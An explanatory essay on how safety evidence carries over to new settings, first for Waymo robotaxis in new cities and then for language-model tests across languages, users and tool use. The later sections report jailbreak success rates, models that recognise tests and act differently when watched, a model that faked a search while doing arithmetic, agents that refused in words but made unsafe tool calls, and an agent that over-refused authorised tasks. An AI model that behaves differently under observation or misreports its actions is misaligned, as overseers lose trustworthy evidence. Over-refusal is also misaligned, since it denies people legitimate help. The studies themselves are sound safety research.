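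A fleet that always stops for snow cannot collect the safety record that could justify driving in it. Suppose a fleet in Denver drove as much as Waymo's did in Atlanta in the spring of 2026, 3.2 million miles in three months, and a tenth of its winter miles were on snow. It would drive about 320,000 miles on snow in a quarter. At Waymo's combined benchmark, it would need about 800,000 miles on snow without an injury crash to show that it beat human drivers, or 400,000 if people crash twice as often in snow, which would take one or two winters. For serious injuries, at the usual human rate of 0.21 per million miles, it would need about 14 million miles on snow, which would take more than 20 winters in Denver alone. Fleets in several snowy cities could reach that total sooner, but only if their records can be pooled, and Waymo has yet to publish any driverless snow record.

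## What operators and regulators accept, and what incidents have shown

Waymo decides whether its cars are ready for a new city before they have a record there, so it could open in Denver without a driverless record in snow. In some places a regulator then has to agree. Both must judge how much the evidence from earlier cities counts, and incidents after launch sometimes show that they judged wrongly.

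### What Waymo reuses and what it redoes

Since 2020 Waymo has based its deployment decisions on general engineering methods that it applies everywhere and, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a thorough analysis of the risks specific to one ODD. Collision-avoidance testing involves both. The simulator and the pass criteria can stay the same, but Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo draws up a set of scenarios for each ODD and runs the candidate software through all of them. The results can lead Waymo to change the scope or scale of the planned service.

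*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out Waymo's guidelines for final approval. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same twelve criteria to a new area as to a major software update or a new vehicle. A steering committee and a Safety Board check that the remaining risk stays within preset targets. Waymo acknowledges that every new geography brings new uncertainty.

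In *Building a credible case for safety*, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe how the safety case brings this evidence together. A safety case for a new city also has to explain why each piece of older evidence still applies. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo checks this in what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers ask whether the evidence is representative and applicable, and they treat the performance figures as predictions until the cars are deployed.

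Waymo formally claims only that earlier evidence supports its method, which it must apply again in each city. According to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo compares the ADS's driving in the new city with a proven baseline, looks for local characteristics and refines the software where needed. Waymo adds that these local nuances are "becoming fewer with every city". It could support that claim by publishing how many changes each city required. The comparison can find only differences that show up often enough during supervised driving.

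Waymo's public statements rely more on its record in earlier cities. Mass Transit's *Waymo, meet Pittsburgh* reports that when the company's cars arrived there, still with human drivers, a spokesman said Waymo has over 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than drivers "where we operate". The qualifier makes the statement accurate, but a resident would naturally hear it as a forecast for Pittsburgh. That forecast would assume that the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to human drivers' stays the same in a new city, but the Phoenix ratio predicted injury crashes in later cities less accurately than Waymo's Phoenix crash rate alone did.

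### Entering San Francisco and Denver

Waymo starts by mapping a city's streets, including lanes, signals and crossings. The map can reveal a support gap, such as a kind of junction that no earlier city had, but it provides no evidence of how the ADS will behave there.

In San Francisco, Waymo next ran simulations and closed-course tests. In 2021 it drove more than 2.7 million miles on the city's streets with specialists at the wheel (Waymo, 2022). It used these miles to train the system, check the realism of its simulations and evaluate the driving. At the current benchmark, human drivers would have about 18 injury crashes over that distance, but only one with a serious injury. The supervised miles could therefore provide substantial evidence about injury crashes, if one trusts the simulations of what would have happened without the specialists, but very little about serious ones.

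Selected members of the public, called Trusted Testers, rode in the cars for about six months. Carrying passengers changes the exposure mix, because the car has to go where they want and stop where they are standing. According to Waymo (2022), the first cars with nobody at the wheel began carrying Waymo employees in March 2022. With no specialist at the wheel, there was no need to guess what one had prevented. But employees travel to different places and at different hours from the public, so the mix changed again when the service opened to everyone in June 2024.

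In July 2026 Waymo announced driverless operation in Denver and three other cities, at first only for employees. It gave no date for public rides (Quartz, 2026), which began in Denver on 1 September. The employee stage lasted about two months there, compared with more than two years in San Francisco, partly because of California's permits. Two months is too short to measure injury crashes unless the fleet is large, but it can reveal frequent problems, such as cars that block a lane while a passenger gets in. Waymo relied on supervised driving, simulations and evidence from other cities for confidence about injuries.

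### What California, Europe and Britain require

California approves autonomous vehicle deployment for specific areas. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs a new approval before it adds a geographic area or a type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or lifts a restriction on conditions such as snow or fog. For initial approval, the manufacturer of an ordinary robotaxi must have driven 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD under a California testing permit. An expansion requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, and miles driven in Phoenix count towards neither total.

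These distances are too short to establish a crash rate, since human drivers would have only about 0.1 injury crashes in 25,000 miles. The rules also don't specify how many of the 25,000 miles must be in the new area. The requirement makes more sense as a way to ensure that the ADS has encountered local conditions. The claim about crashes then depends heavily on the safety case, which the public may never see in full because the department protects confidential business information.

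To expand, a heavy-truck manufacturer needs more test miles (250,000), but up to 200,000 of them may come from another jurisdiction if the ODD there is the same or comparable. In the terms used for drug trials, a mile from a comparable ODD elsewhere gets a weight of one, up to the cap, and any other mile from elsewhere gets zero.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) defines "same" and "comparable" ODDs. Two ODDs are the same if their road type, lanes, speeds, environment and traffic characteristics are identical. A comparable ODD is similar enough in its roads, speed and lane use, climate, signs and markings to demonstrate safe operation under California's conditions. The definition of "comparable" does not include traffic characteristics. A truck company could therefore satisfy the listed tests with miles from a state whose drivers merge quite differently, which would be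 a conditional shift, unless the department asks about that difference when it evaluates the evidence.

European rules rely less on fixed mileage. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) explains that the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles ties acceptance criteria to the system's ODD. A manufacturer therefore needs a human benchmark suited to the place where the system will operate. The regulation's indicative criterion is one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is one per 200 million miles, and confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice Waymo's entire driverless record. Manufacturers therefore have to rely mostly on argument, simulation and evidence from other areas, even to meet a local criterion.

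The review found no such link to a concrete ODD in the older UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulators adopted the broader Regulation 185 for cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the new regulation as based on a safety case and a safety management system. A representative of Japan told the regulators in March that the drafts relied more on these and on in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report.

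Countries that apply a UN regulation normally accept each other's approvals under it. A vehicle type's approval can therefore apply in a country where some of the evidence behind it may not, although national authorities still control traffic law and taxi services. It is therefore important that the authority granting the approval asks which parts of the safety case depend on its own country's roads.

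Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in its intended locations and circumstances, which the authorisation specifies. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An operator can also apply for a permit to run a robotaxi service in a stated area, and the local licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi or minicab service. The Act sets no minimum mileage, so the assessment determines how much a safety record from abroad counts.

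| Rules | Is approval tied to an area? | Does a record from another area count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, robotaxis | Yes, and each new area needs approval | Not towards the required test miles |
| California, heavy trucks | Yes, and each new area needs approval | For up to 80% of the test miles, if conditions are the same or comparable |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Through the ODD, which also shapes the safety criteria | As part of the manufacturer's argument |
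| UN Regulation 185 | Approval covers a vehicle type | As part of the safety case |
| Great Britain | Yes, to stated locations and circumstances | At the Secretary of State's judgement |

Apart from California's provision for trucks, none of these rules gives a method for weighting miles driven elsewhere. The regulators leave that to the safety case, much as standards bodies leave proven-in-use claims to the assessor.

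### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta did not, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

The Atlanta incident led Austin's school district to review video from its own buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the district found 20 illegal passings since the first week of classes in August. NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* reports that Atlanta's schools counted at least six between May and December. Children were visible in six of the Austin videos that a local television station reviewed. Nobody was hurt.

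Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company installed new software between 5 and 17 November, The Washington Times (2025) reports, and said it believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Both districts had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused to suspend service. Austin had little power to insist, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017.

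The evidence suggests that the fault was general, not specific to Atlanta and Austin, where people noticed it. The same behaviour appeared in both cities, Waymo did not mention either city's streets in its explanation, and the company corrected the fault with one update for thousands of cars. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that NHTSA reasoned similarly, concluding that such incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

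Austin also had cameras on its buses, which many places lack, but nobody examined the recordings for weeks until the news from Atlanta. A city without cameras, or with few school buses, could have had the same fault without anyone counting the incidents. Austin's higher total doesn't show that its streets were harder to drive, because its fleet drove more miles than Atlanta's. If the fault arrived with a software release in 2025, that would also explain why nobody had reported it earlier in Phoenix or San Francisco, though the public accounts don't establish when it began.

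The incidents continued after the software fix. Austin officials reported at least three passings after 17 November, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, lists others on 12 and 14 January 2026. The district had documented 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Austin's layout may matter after all if these later cases cluster on particular roads or bus routes, which investigators can check with the videos they have.

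The school bus problem did not show up in Waymo's published crash record. Its Austin fleet's injury crash rate to December 2025 was far below the human benchmark. The fleet probably drove 4 to 5 million miles between the start of the school year and early December, so the 20 recorded passings work out to about one per 220,000 miles, roughly seven times the rate of injury crashes. The true rate may be higher because only buses with working cameras could record passings. A 25,000-mile test, the distance California requires for an expansion, would have had about an 11% chance of including even one passing, and almost no chance in July, when schools were closed.

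### A street market and a power cut

Some incidents depend on what is happening in a city on a particular day. KUNC reported that a Waymo drove past barricades into a Denver farmers' market, on a street the organisers had closed for the event. The weakness behind this incident is probably not specific to Denver. The construction zones that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways were also temporary closures on mapped roads, which suggests that the cars have a general difficulty recognising when a familiar road is shut. Two kinds of incident are only weak evidence for that, but testers could check it directly by placing barricades in many layouts on a closed course.

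On 20 December 2025 a power cut left traffic signals dark across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow. The company also said its fleet had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

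A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this failure in any city. The failure depended on the number of cars, the extent of the power cut and the number of staff available. A safety case for a new city would have to address all of these even if the software were identical. Since July 2026, California has required operators, within two minutes of a message from emergency officials, to tell their fleets to leave or avoid an area. That should keep more cars from driving into a blackout, but it does little for those already stuck.

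### What one incident can establish

A single incident can refute a claim that something never happens. The Atlanta video refuted any claim that the ADS always stays stopped for a school bus, and the passing on 12 January refuted any claim that the November update had fixed the fault. Neither incident refuted Waymo's statement that its cars did better than human drivers, because that statement compares two rates. Testing it would require knowing how many times Waymos and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus, and how often each group drove past. Austin's cameras also record violations by human drivers, so the district may already have some of the data on them.

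One incident gives almost no information about the incident rate, even when the mileage is known, because the top of the 95% interval is about 220 times the bottom. The interval also assumes that every incident was recorded. School-bus videos, news reports and complaints miss many incidents, so a city may have more reports only because it has more cameras.

Evidence of failure can transfer better than evidence of success. When fleets share software, a fault seen in Atlanta is likely to be present in Austin and to cause trouble there when the same trigger occurs. Miles driven without a problem in Atlanta are weaker evidence for Austin because they may include few of those triggers. In this case, one failure in Atlanta led people to about 20 in Austin that millions of miles without a reported problem had not revealed. The inference can be wrong if the new area lacks the trigger (for example,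 if it has no yellow buses) or if the operator has already fixed the software.

An operator can use this by reconstructing each incident in simulation, testing every current release on variations of it, and counting how often the trigger occurs in each city it serves. Others can help before the operator does, such as a school district with cameras on its buses, which could review its footage in the first weeks of a new robotaxi service instead of waiting for a video from another city.

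## Language-model safety tests across languages, users and applications

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also used in settings where they have had little testing. A developer's safety evidence comes mostly from fixed sets of prompts. Testers send harmful requests and count how many the model answers, send harmless requests and count how many it refuses, and, for uses such as medical advice, count its mistakes. Harmful answers and wrong refusals have to be considered together, because a model could avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request.

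A language model's new operating area may be another language, group of users, or application, such as one where the model can send emails and run programs. Moving to any of these can change how often people make each kind of request (a covariate shift) or how often the model fails on the same request (a conditional shift). It can also introduce requests that the tests did not include (a support gap).

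### One test set in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The testers started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). They translated these into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, though some languages got only part of the set. Two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts, and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

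On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers to these prompts were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. English was about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below it for the other, though comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap.

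The Cantonese results offer only limited reassurance. Answers that were acceptable only in English were about as common as answers that were acceptable only in Cantonese, but the Cantonese set had just 148 prompts and none about jailbreaking, where the other languages did worst. Results from sets this small are also subject to chance. If 85% of answers to 100 prompts are acceptable, the 95% interval is about 7 percentage points either way. The published results also come from a single run per language.

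Other studies found wider gaps. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers up to 59 languages and measures the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely. Translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against the open models tested, which were Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested three models in six languages. One model's attack success rate exceeded 45% in Gujarati and Kannada, while results in Hindi and Marathi were steadier. A good result in Hindi is therefore weak evidence of safety in Gujarati, even though the two languages are related and both are widely spoken in India.

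Refusals of harmless prompts vary at least as much. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that the small model Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused about 22% to 33% in most languages, and Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. A test that counted only harmful answers might have rated Mistral-7B highly in Punjabi, even though the model is of little use to Punjabi speakers.

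### Translation, competence and grading

A measured gap between two languages can come from the model, the translation or the grader. Vij and colleagues found that real differences in the answers caused over 80% of the disagreements between English and non-English verdicts, which suggests that most of the gap they measured is real. They still warn that literal translation is not enough. For example, it turns a prompt full of English names into a mixture of two languages.

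*How I Aligned Your Model* compared translated prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. In all eight languages it singles out, the adapted prompts succeeded more often against the smaller Apertus model, but in most of them they succeeded less often against the other models. A translated test set can therefore overstate or understate safety, depending on the model. Checking the translations is also laborious. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Claude Opus translated 199 harmful prompts into five Indian languages and an automatic tool scored every translation, but native speakers checked only a small sample.

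A model can also look safer in a language because it is less competent in that language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that, on one set of adversarial prompts, refusals by Qwen2.5-7B rose by 41.1 points in Bengali and 40.0 in Hindi. Even when Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse, its answers scored lower for harmfulness outside English (51 out of 100) than in English (73). The paper attributes this to models following long role-play prompts less competently in other languages. A limit on answer length added to the effect, because other scripts need more tokens (the units in which a model writes). The limit therefore cut off more of the non-English answers and made them less specific.

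Safety that comes from a model's poor grasp of a language disappears as the model improves. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives capability scores for its models by language. Yoruba scores lower than the languages listed near it, from 87.0% for the weakest model to 98.5% for the strongest. A harmfulness score from a model that barely follows Yoruba would be weak evidence about a successor that follows it well, so the developer would have to repeat the test even if the safety training had not changed.

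Grading is a further problem. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a second model as the judge. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gap between English and any other language. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer.

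Such errors can hide a real difference in safety between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 18% in Telugu. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only half of them in Telugu, and never flags a harmless one, the measured rate is 9% in both languages. Having people grade a few hundred answers in each language would let the tester estimate the judge's error rates and correct the results of the full test.

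### What Anthropic publishes by language

The studies with the widest gaps mostly used small or open models, and the largest commercial models may do better. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. These are all major world languages, so the result provides little evidence about Telugu or Yoruba.

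Topics made much more difference than languages. Mythos Preview's rate was 1.4 points lower than that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. If a third of the harmful requests to an advice line were about illegal drugs, those questions alone would push the failure rate above 8%. The average of 97.84% depends on the test's mix of topics, just as a crash rate depends on the mix of driving conditions.

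Claude's responses in real conversations also differ by language. Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations, and The Decoder reported the finding under the title *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The difference is hard to attribute to the model alone, since people who write in Hindi may want different things from people who write in Russian. The study's four measures of expressed values also capture only a small part of the variation between conversations.

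### When ordinary people use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with members of the public instead of testers. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including a bleed on the brain and gallstones, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

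| Where the researchers looked for a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Answer from the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies while talking to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's own final answer | under 34.5% |

The rate falls by about 26 points between the first two rows, mainly because people left out symptoms or the model misread their messages. It falls by at least another 34 points because participants did not take up the right suggestion when they saw it. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions participants finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

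Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Neither tests of the model alone nor a standard set of medical exam questions predicted this. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while participants using it scored below 20%.

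Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, a common and cheap substitute. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores showed no relationship to real people's scores across scenarios. A simulated patient reads the scenario and describes it in an orderly way. Simulated drivers modelled on one city raise a similar difficulty, but Bean and colleagues could measure the error because they had real people to compare with.

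The study tested models from 2024, and its participants read about symptoms instead of having them. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with real users. The participants were English-speaking adults recruited through an online panel. The study did not include children, confused people or people with little English, whom bad advice could harm most.

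Part of the problem is that patients describe their concerns less clearly than written test cases do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague worry and a description that a clinician can use. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A written test case gives the model the information that doctors would have to ask for.

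Questions in patients' own words are closer to real use. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors rated four public chatbots' answers to 222 such questions. Depending on the chatbot, they judged 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. The ratings cover only the answers, so they don't measure the drop in performance that Bean and colleagues found when people had to act on a chatbot's answer.

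Trained users can reverse the result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work through cases with or without a model. Students with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students knew which details mattered and could recognise a plausible answer, and the British participants failed at both. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the difference is due to training. A hospital that used the student trial as evidence for a public advice line would be making a large and risky assumption about its users' skills.

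### How the test collects the answer

The format of a test can change the result even when the medical facts stay the same. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study made the chatbot choose one of four lettered options, from staying at home to going to the emergency department, and barred it from asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the study's 60 basic cases to six other models in several formats.

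| Format | Right urgency, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, the four clear emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Three formats give similar overall scores, but their emergency failure rates differ threefold. The 50% failure rate is less alarming than it looks, because every free answer counted as too mild still recommended same-day care. In addition, 60% of the free answers told patients to go to hospital if they had some further sign. A single-message test can't credit that advice, because nobody replies to say whether the sign is present.

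In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Format effects depend on the model and the case, so a tester can't correct for them with one adjustment. With only four emergency cases, a single awkward one also changes the rate a lot, and all the failures in the exam-style format came from one asthma case.

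### From chat to tools

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files, send messages or run code. Most safety training and testing was developed for chat, where the worst a model can do is write something harmful. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared the same models with and without tools on three sets of harmful requests that combine text and images. The rates below are the shares of harmful requests the models failed to refuse.

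| Models | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Open, average | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| Proprietary, average | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |

Every model got worse on every set. Adding a fifth to the chat rate would have fitted both averages, but it would have predicted only 16.3% for Opus 4.6, which had the best record without tools and the largest proportional increase in the table.

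Other tests found much larger changes. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), violations rose from 0% in chat to as much as 85% once the models had tools. Part of that increase is presumably because a model without tools can hardly carry out a forbidden operation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models wrote with what they did. Some models refused a request in words but made the unsafe tool call anyway. In the worst case, tool behaviour did not match the refusal on 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat.

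*Behavior Beyond Text* also looked for a cause inside the models. A pattern of internal activity accompanies refusals in chat, and in four of the five models this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something other than a weaker signal must cause most of them. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) tested how well a refusal signal from chat separates harmful from harmless requests in agent inputs. The signal scored 0.740, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the terms used for driving, the move from chat to tools brings a conditional shift.

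An agent can also fail by doing too little. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, paired tasks that looked routine but were unauthorised with tasks that looked risky but were authorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones that looked risky. The first figure alone would overstate the model's judgement, because much of its record seems to come from avoiding anything that looks dangerous.

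A model's safety results in chat can differ from its results as an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on the standard safety tests as broadly comparable to its predecessor's, with few wrong refusals. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, it helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models evaluated but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Those agent tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. These safeguards can also differ between products. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the two products share an underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Evidence about one therefore applies to the other only for behaviour that the safeguards do not affect.

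### Prediction models in hospitals

Medical researchers studied transfer between settings long before chatbots existed. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis from data such as age and test results. Researchers build the model on one hospital's records and then check it on another's, which they call external validation. They check whether patients with the condition get higher predicted risks than patients without it (discrimination), and whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have it (calibration).

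A model can keep its discrimination in a new hospital and lose its calibration. In an invented example, 20% of patients at the first hospital have the condition and 5% at the second, and the model gives a patient at the second a risk of 30%. If the condition produces the same test results in both places, the analyst can correct the odds for how common it is:

0.30/0.70 × (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.20/0.80) = 0.09

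Odds of 0.09 equal a risk of about 8%, so the uncorrected figure is more than three times too high. The correction needs only one fact about the new hospital, just as a reweighted crash rate needs only the local traffic mix. It fails if the new hospital tests patients later in their illness or defines the condition differently, and only local outcomes can reveal the error. Testers of medical chatbots could also check against outcomes at each new site, but they would have to find out what patients did after the conversation, which a stored chat doesn't record.

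### Models that can recognise a test

All of this evidence depends on models behaving the same way in tests as in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

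A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was under evaluation in 1.20% to 26.80% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Some evidence suggests that such reasoning changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), co-written by UK government researchers, notes that tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because it may misbehave in a simulation if it thinks nothing there has consequences.

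A model's written output is an incomplete guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six. The developer of the Beam model compared how often it mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreaking test, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

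More realistic tests can reduce the problem, though perhaps not remove it, because the dangerous situations that testers most need to study are the hardest to disguise. Britain's AI Security Institute compares its test runs with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, to separate cues in the test environment from cues in the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that the task may unavoidably reveal that it is a test, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models.

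### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues also tried a method that closely resembles reweighting. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the rates are already weighted by what people ask, and nobody has to list the types of request in advance. Over four releases, the team analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

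When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where both methods gave forecasts, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. On average, the replays were no better than simply assuming that every rate would stay as it was for the previous model, though they came closer in 11 of 20 categories. Phoenix's plain crash rate was similarly hard to beat as a forecast for Waymo's later cities.

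The worst forecast was for a behaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removed changes in what users asked. Most of the large errors remained, so the cause was an imperfect copy of the production system. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

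Those forecasts moved a new model into a nearly unchanged setting, whereas a robotaxi launch moves an existing system into a new one. The test with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with volunteers who used older models, is closer to a launch in a new city. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI data to 2.44 with WildChat. Old conversations from other people may therefore still give a rate of roughly the right size for a new group of users. The main study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the accuracy of its forecasts for those is unknown.

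Replaying agents' sessions is harder, because a tool's reply depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used a separate model to imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had the old code, past tool responses and read-only access to live services, a judge model asked to pick the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without those resources, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

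### How the comparison with driving holds up

Testing a language model in a new setting takes far less effort than test-driving a fleet there. The institutes' joint test needed about 6,000 translated prompts, compared with the 13.6 million miles that a serious-injury test takes in Atlanta. Rare failures still require large samples, however. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. By the formula used for crash-free miles, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take 30 million replays without a failure, about 23 times what the team analysed. The limit on replays is computing cost, whereas a fleet would need years of driving, but replays can reveal the failure only if the old conversations include whatever triggers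 it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as driving simulators do with dangerous traffic.

Driving safety can be measured per mile, but language models have no agreed unit of exposure. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, someone who sends ten messages a day would meet the behaviour about 1.3 times a year. The choice of unit matters even more for agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tool calls will fail in about 3% of tasks if each task takes 300 calls. Two models can rank differently depending on whether harm is measured per user, per conversation or per task. Human benchmarks are also rare, although in Bean and colleagues' study the participants who were left to use their usual sources served as one.

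Users also respond to the system far more than other drivers respond to a robotaxi. They reword a request after a refusal, learn what the model is good at, or come to trust it too much. A few look for failures on purpose. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate from one-off prompts can thus be a reasonable guide to accidental harm but a very poor one to deliberate misuse, even in the same language and product.

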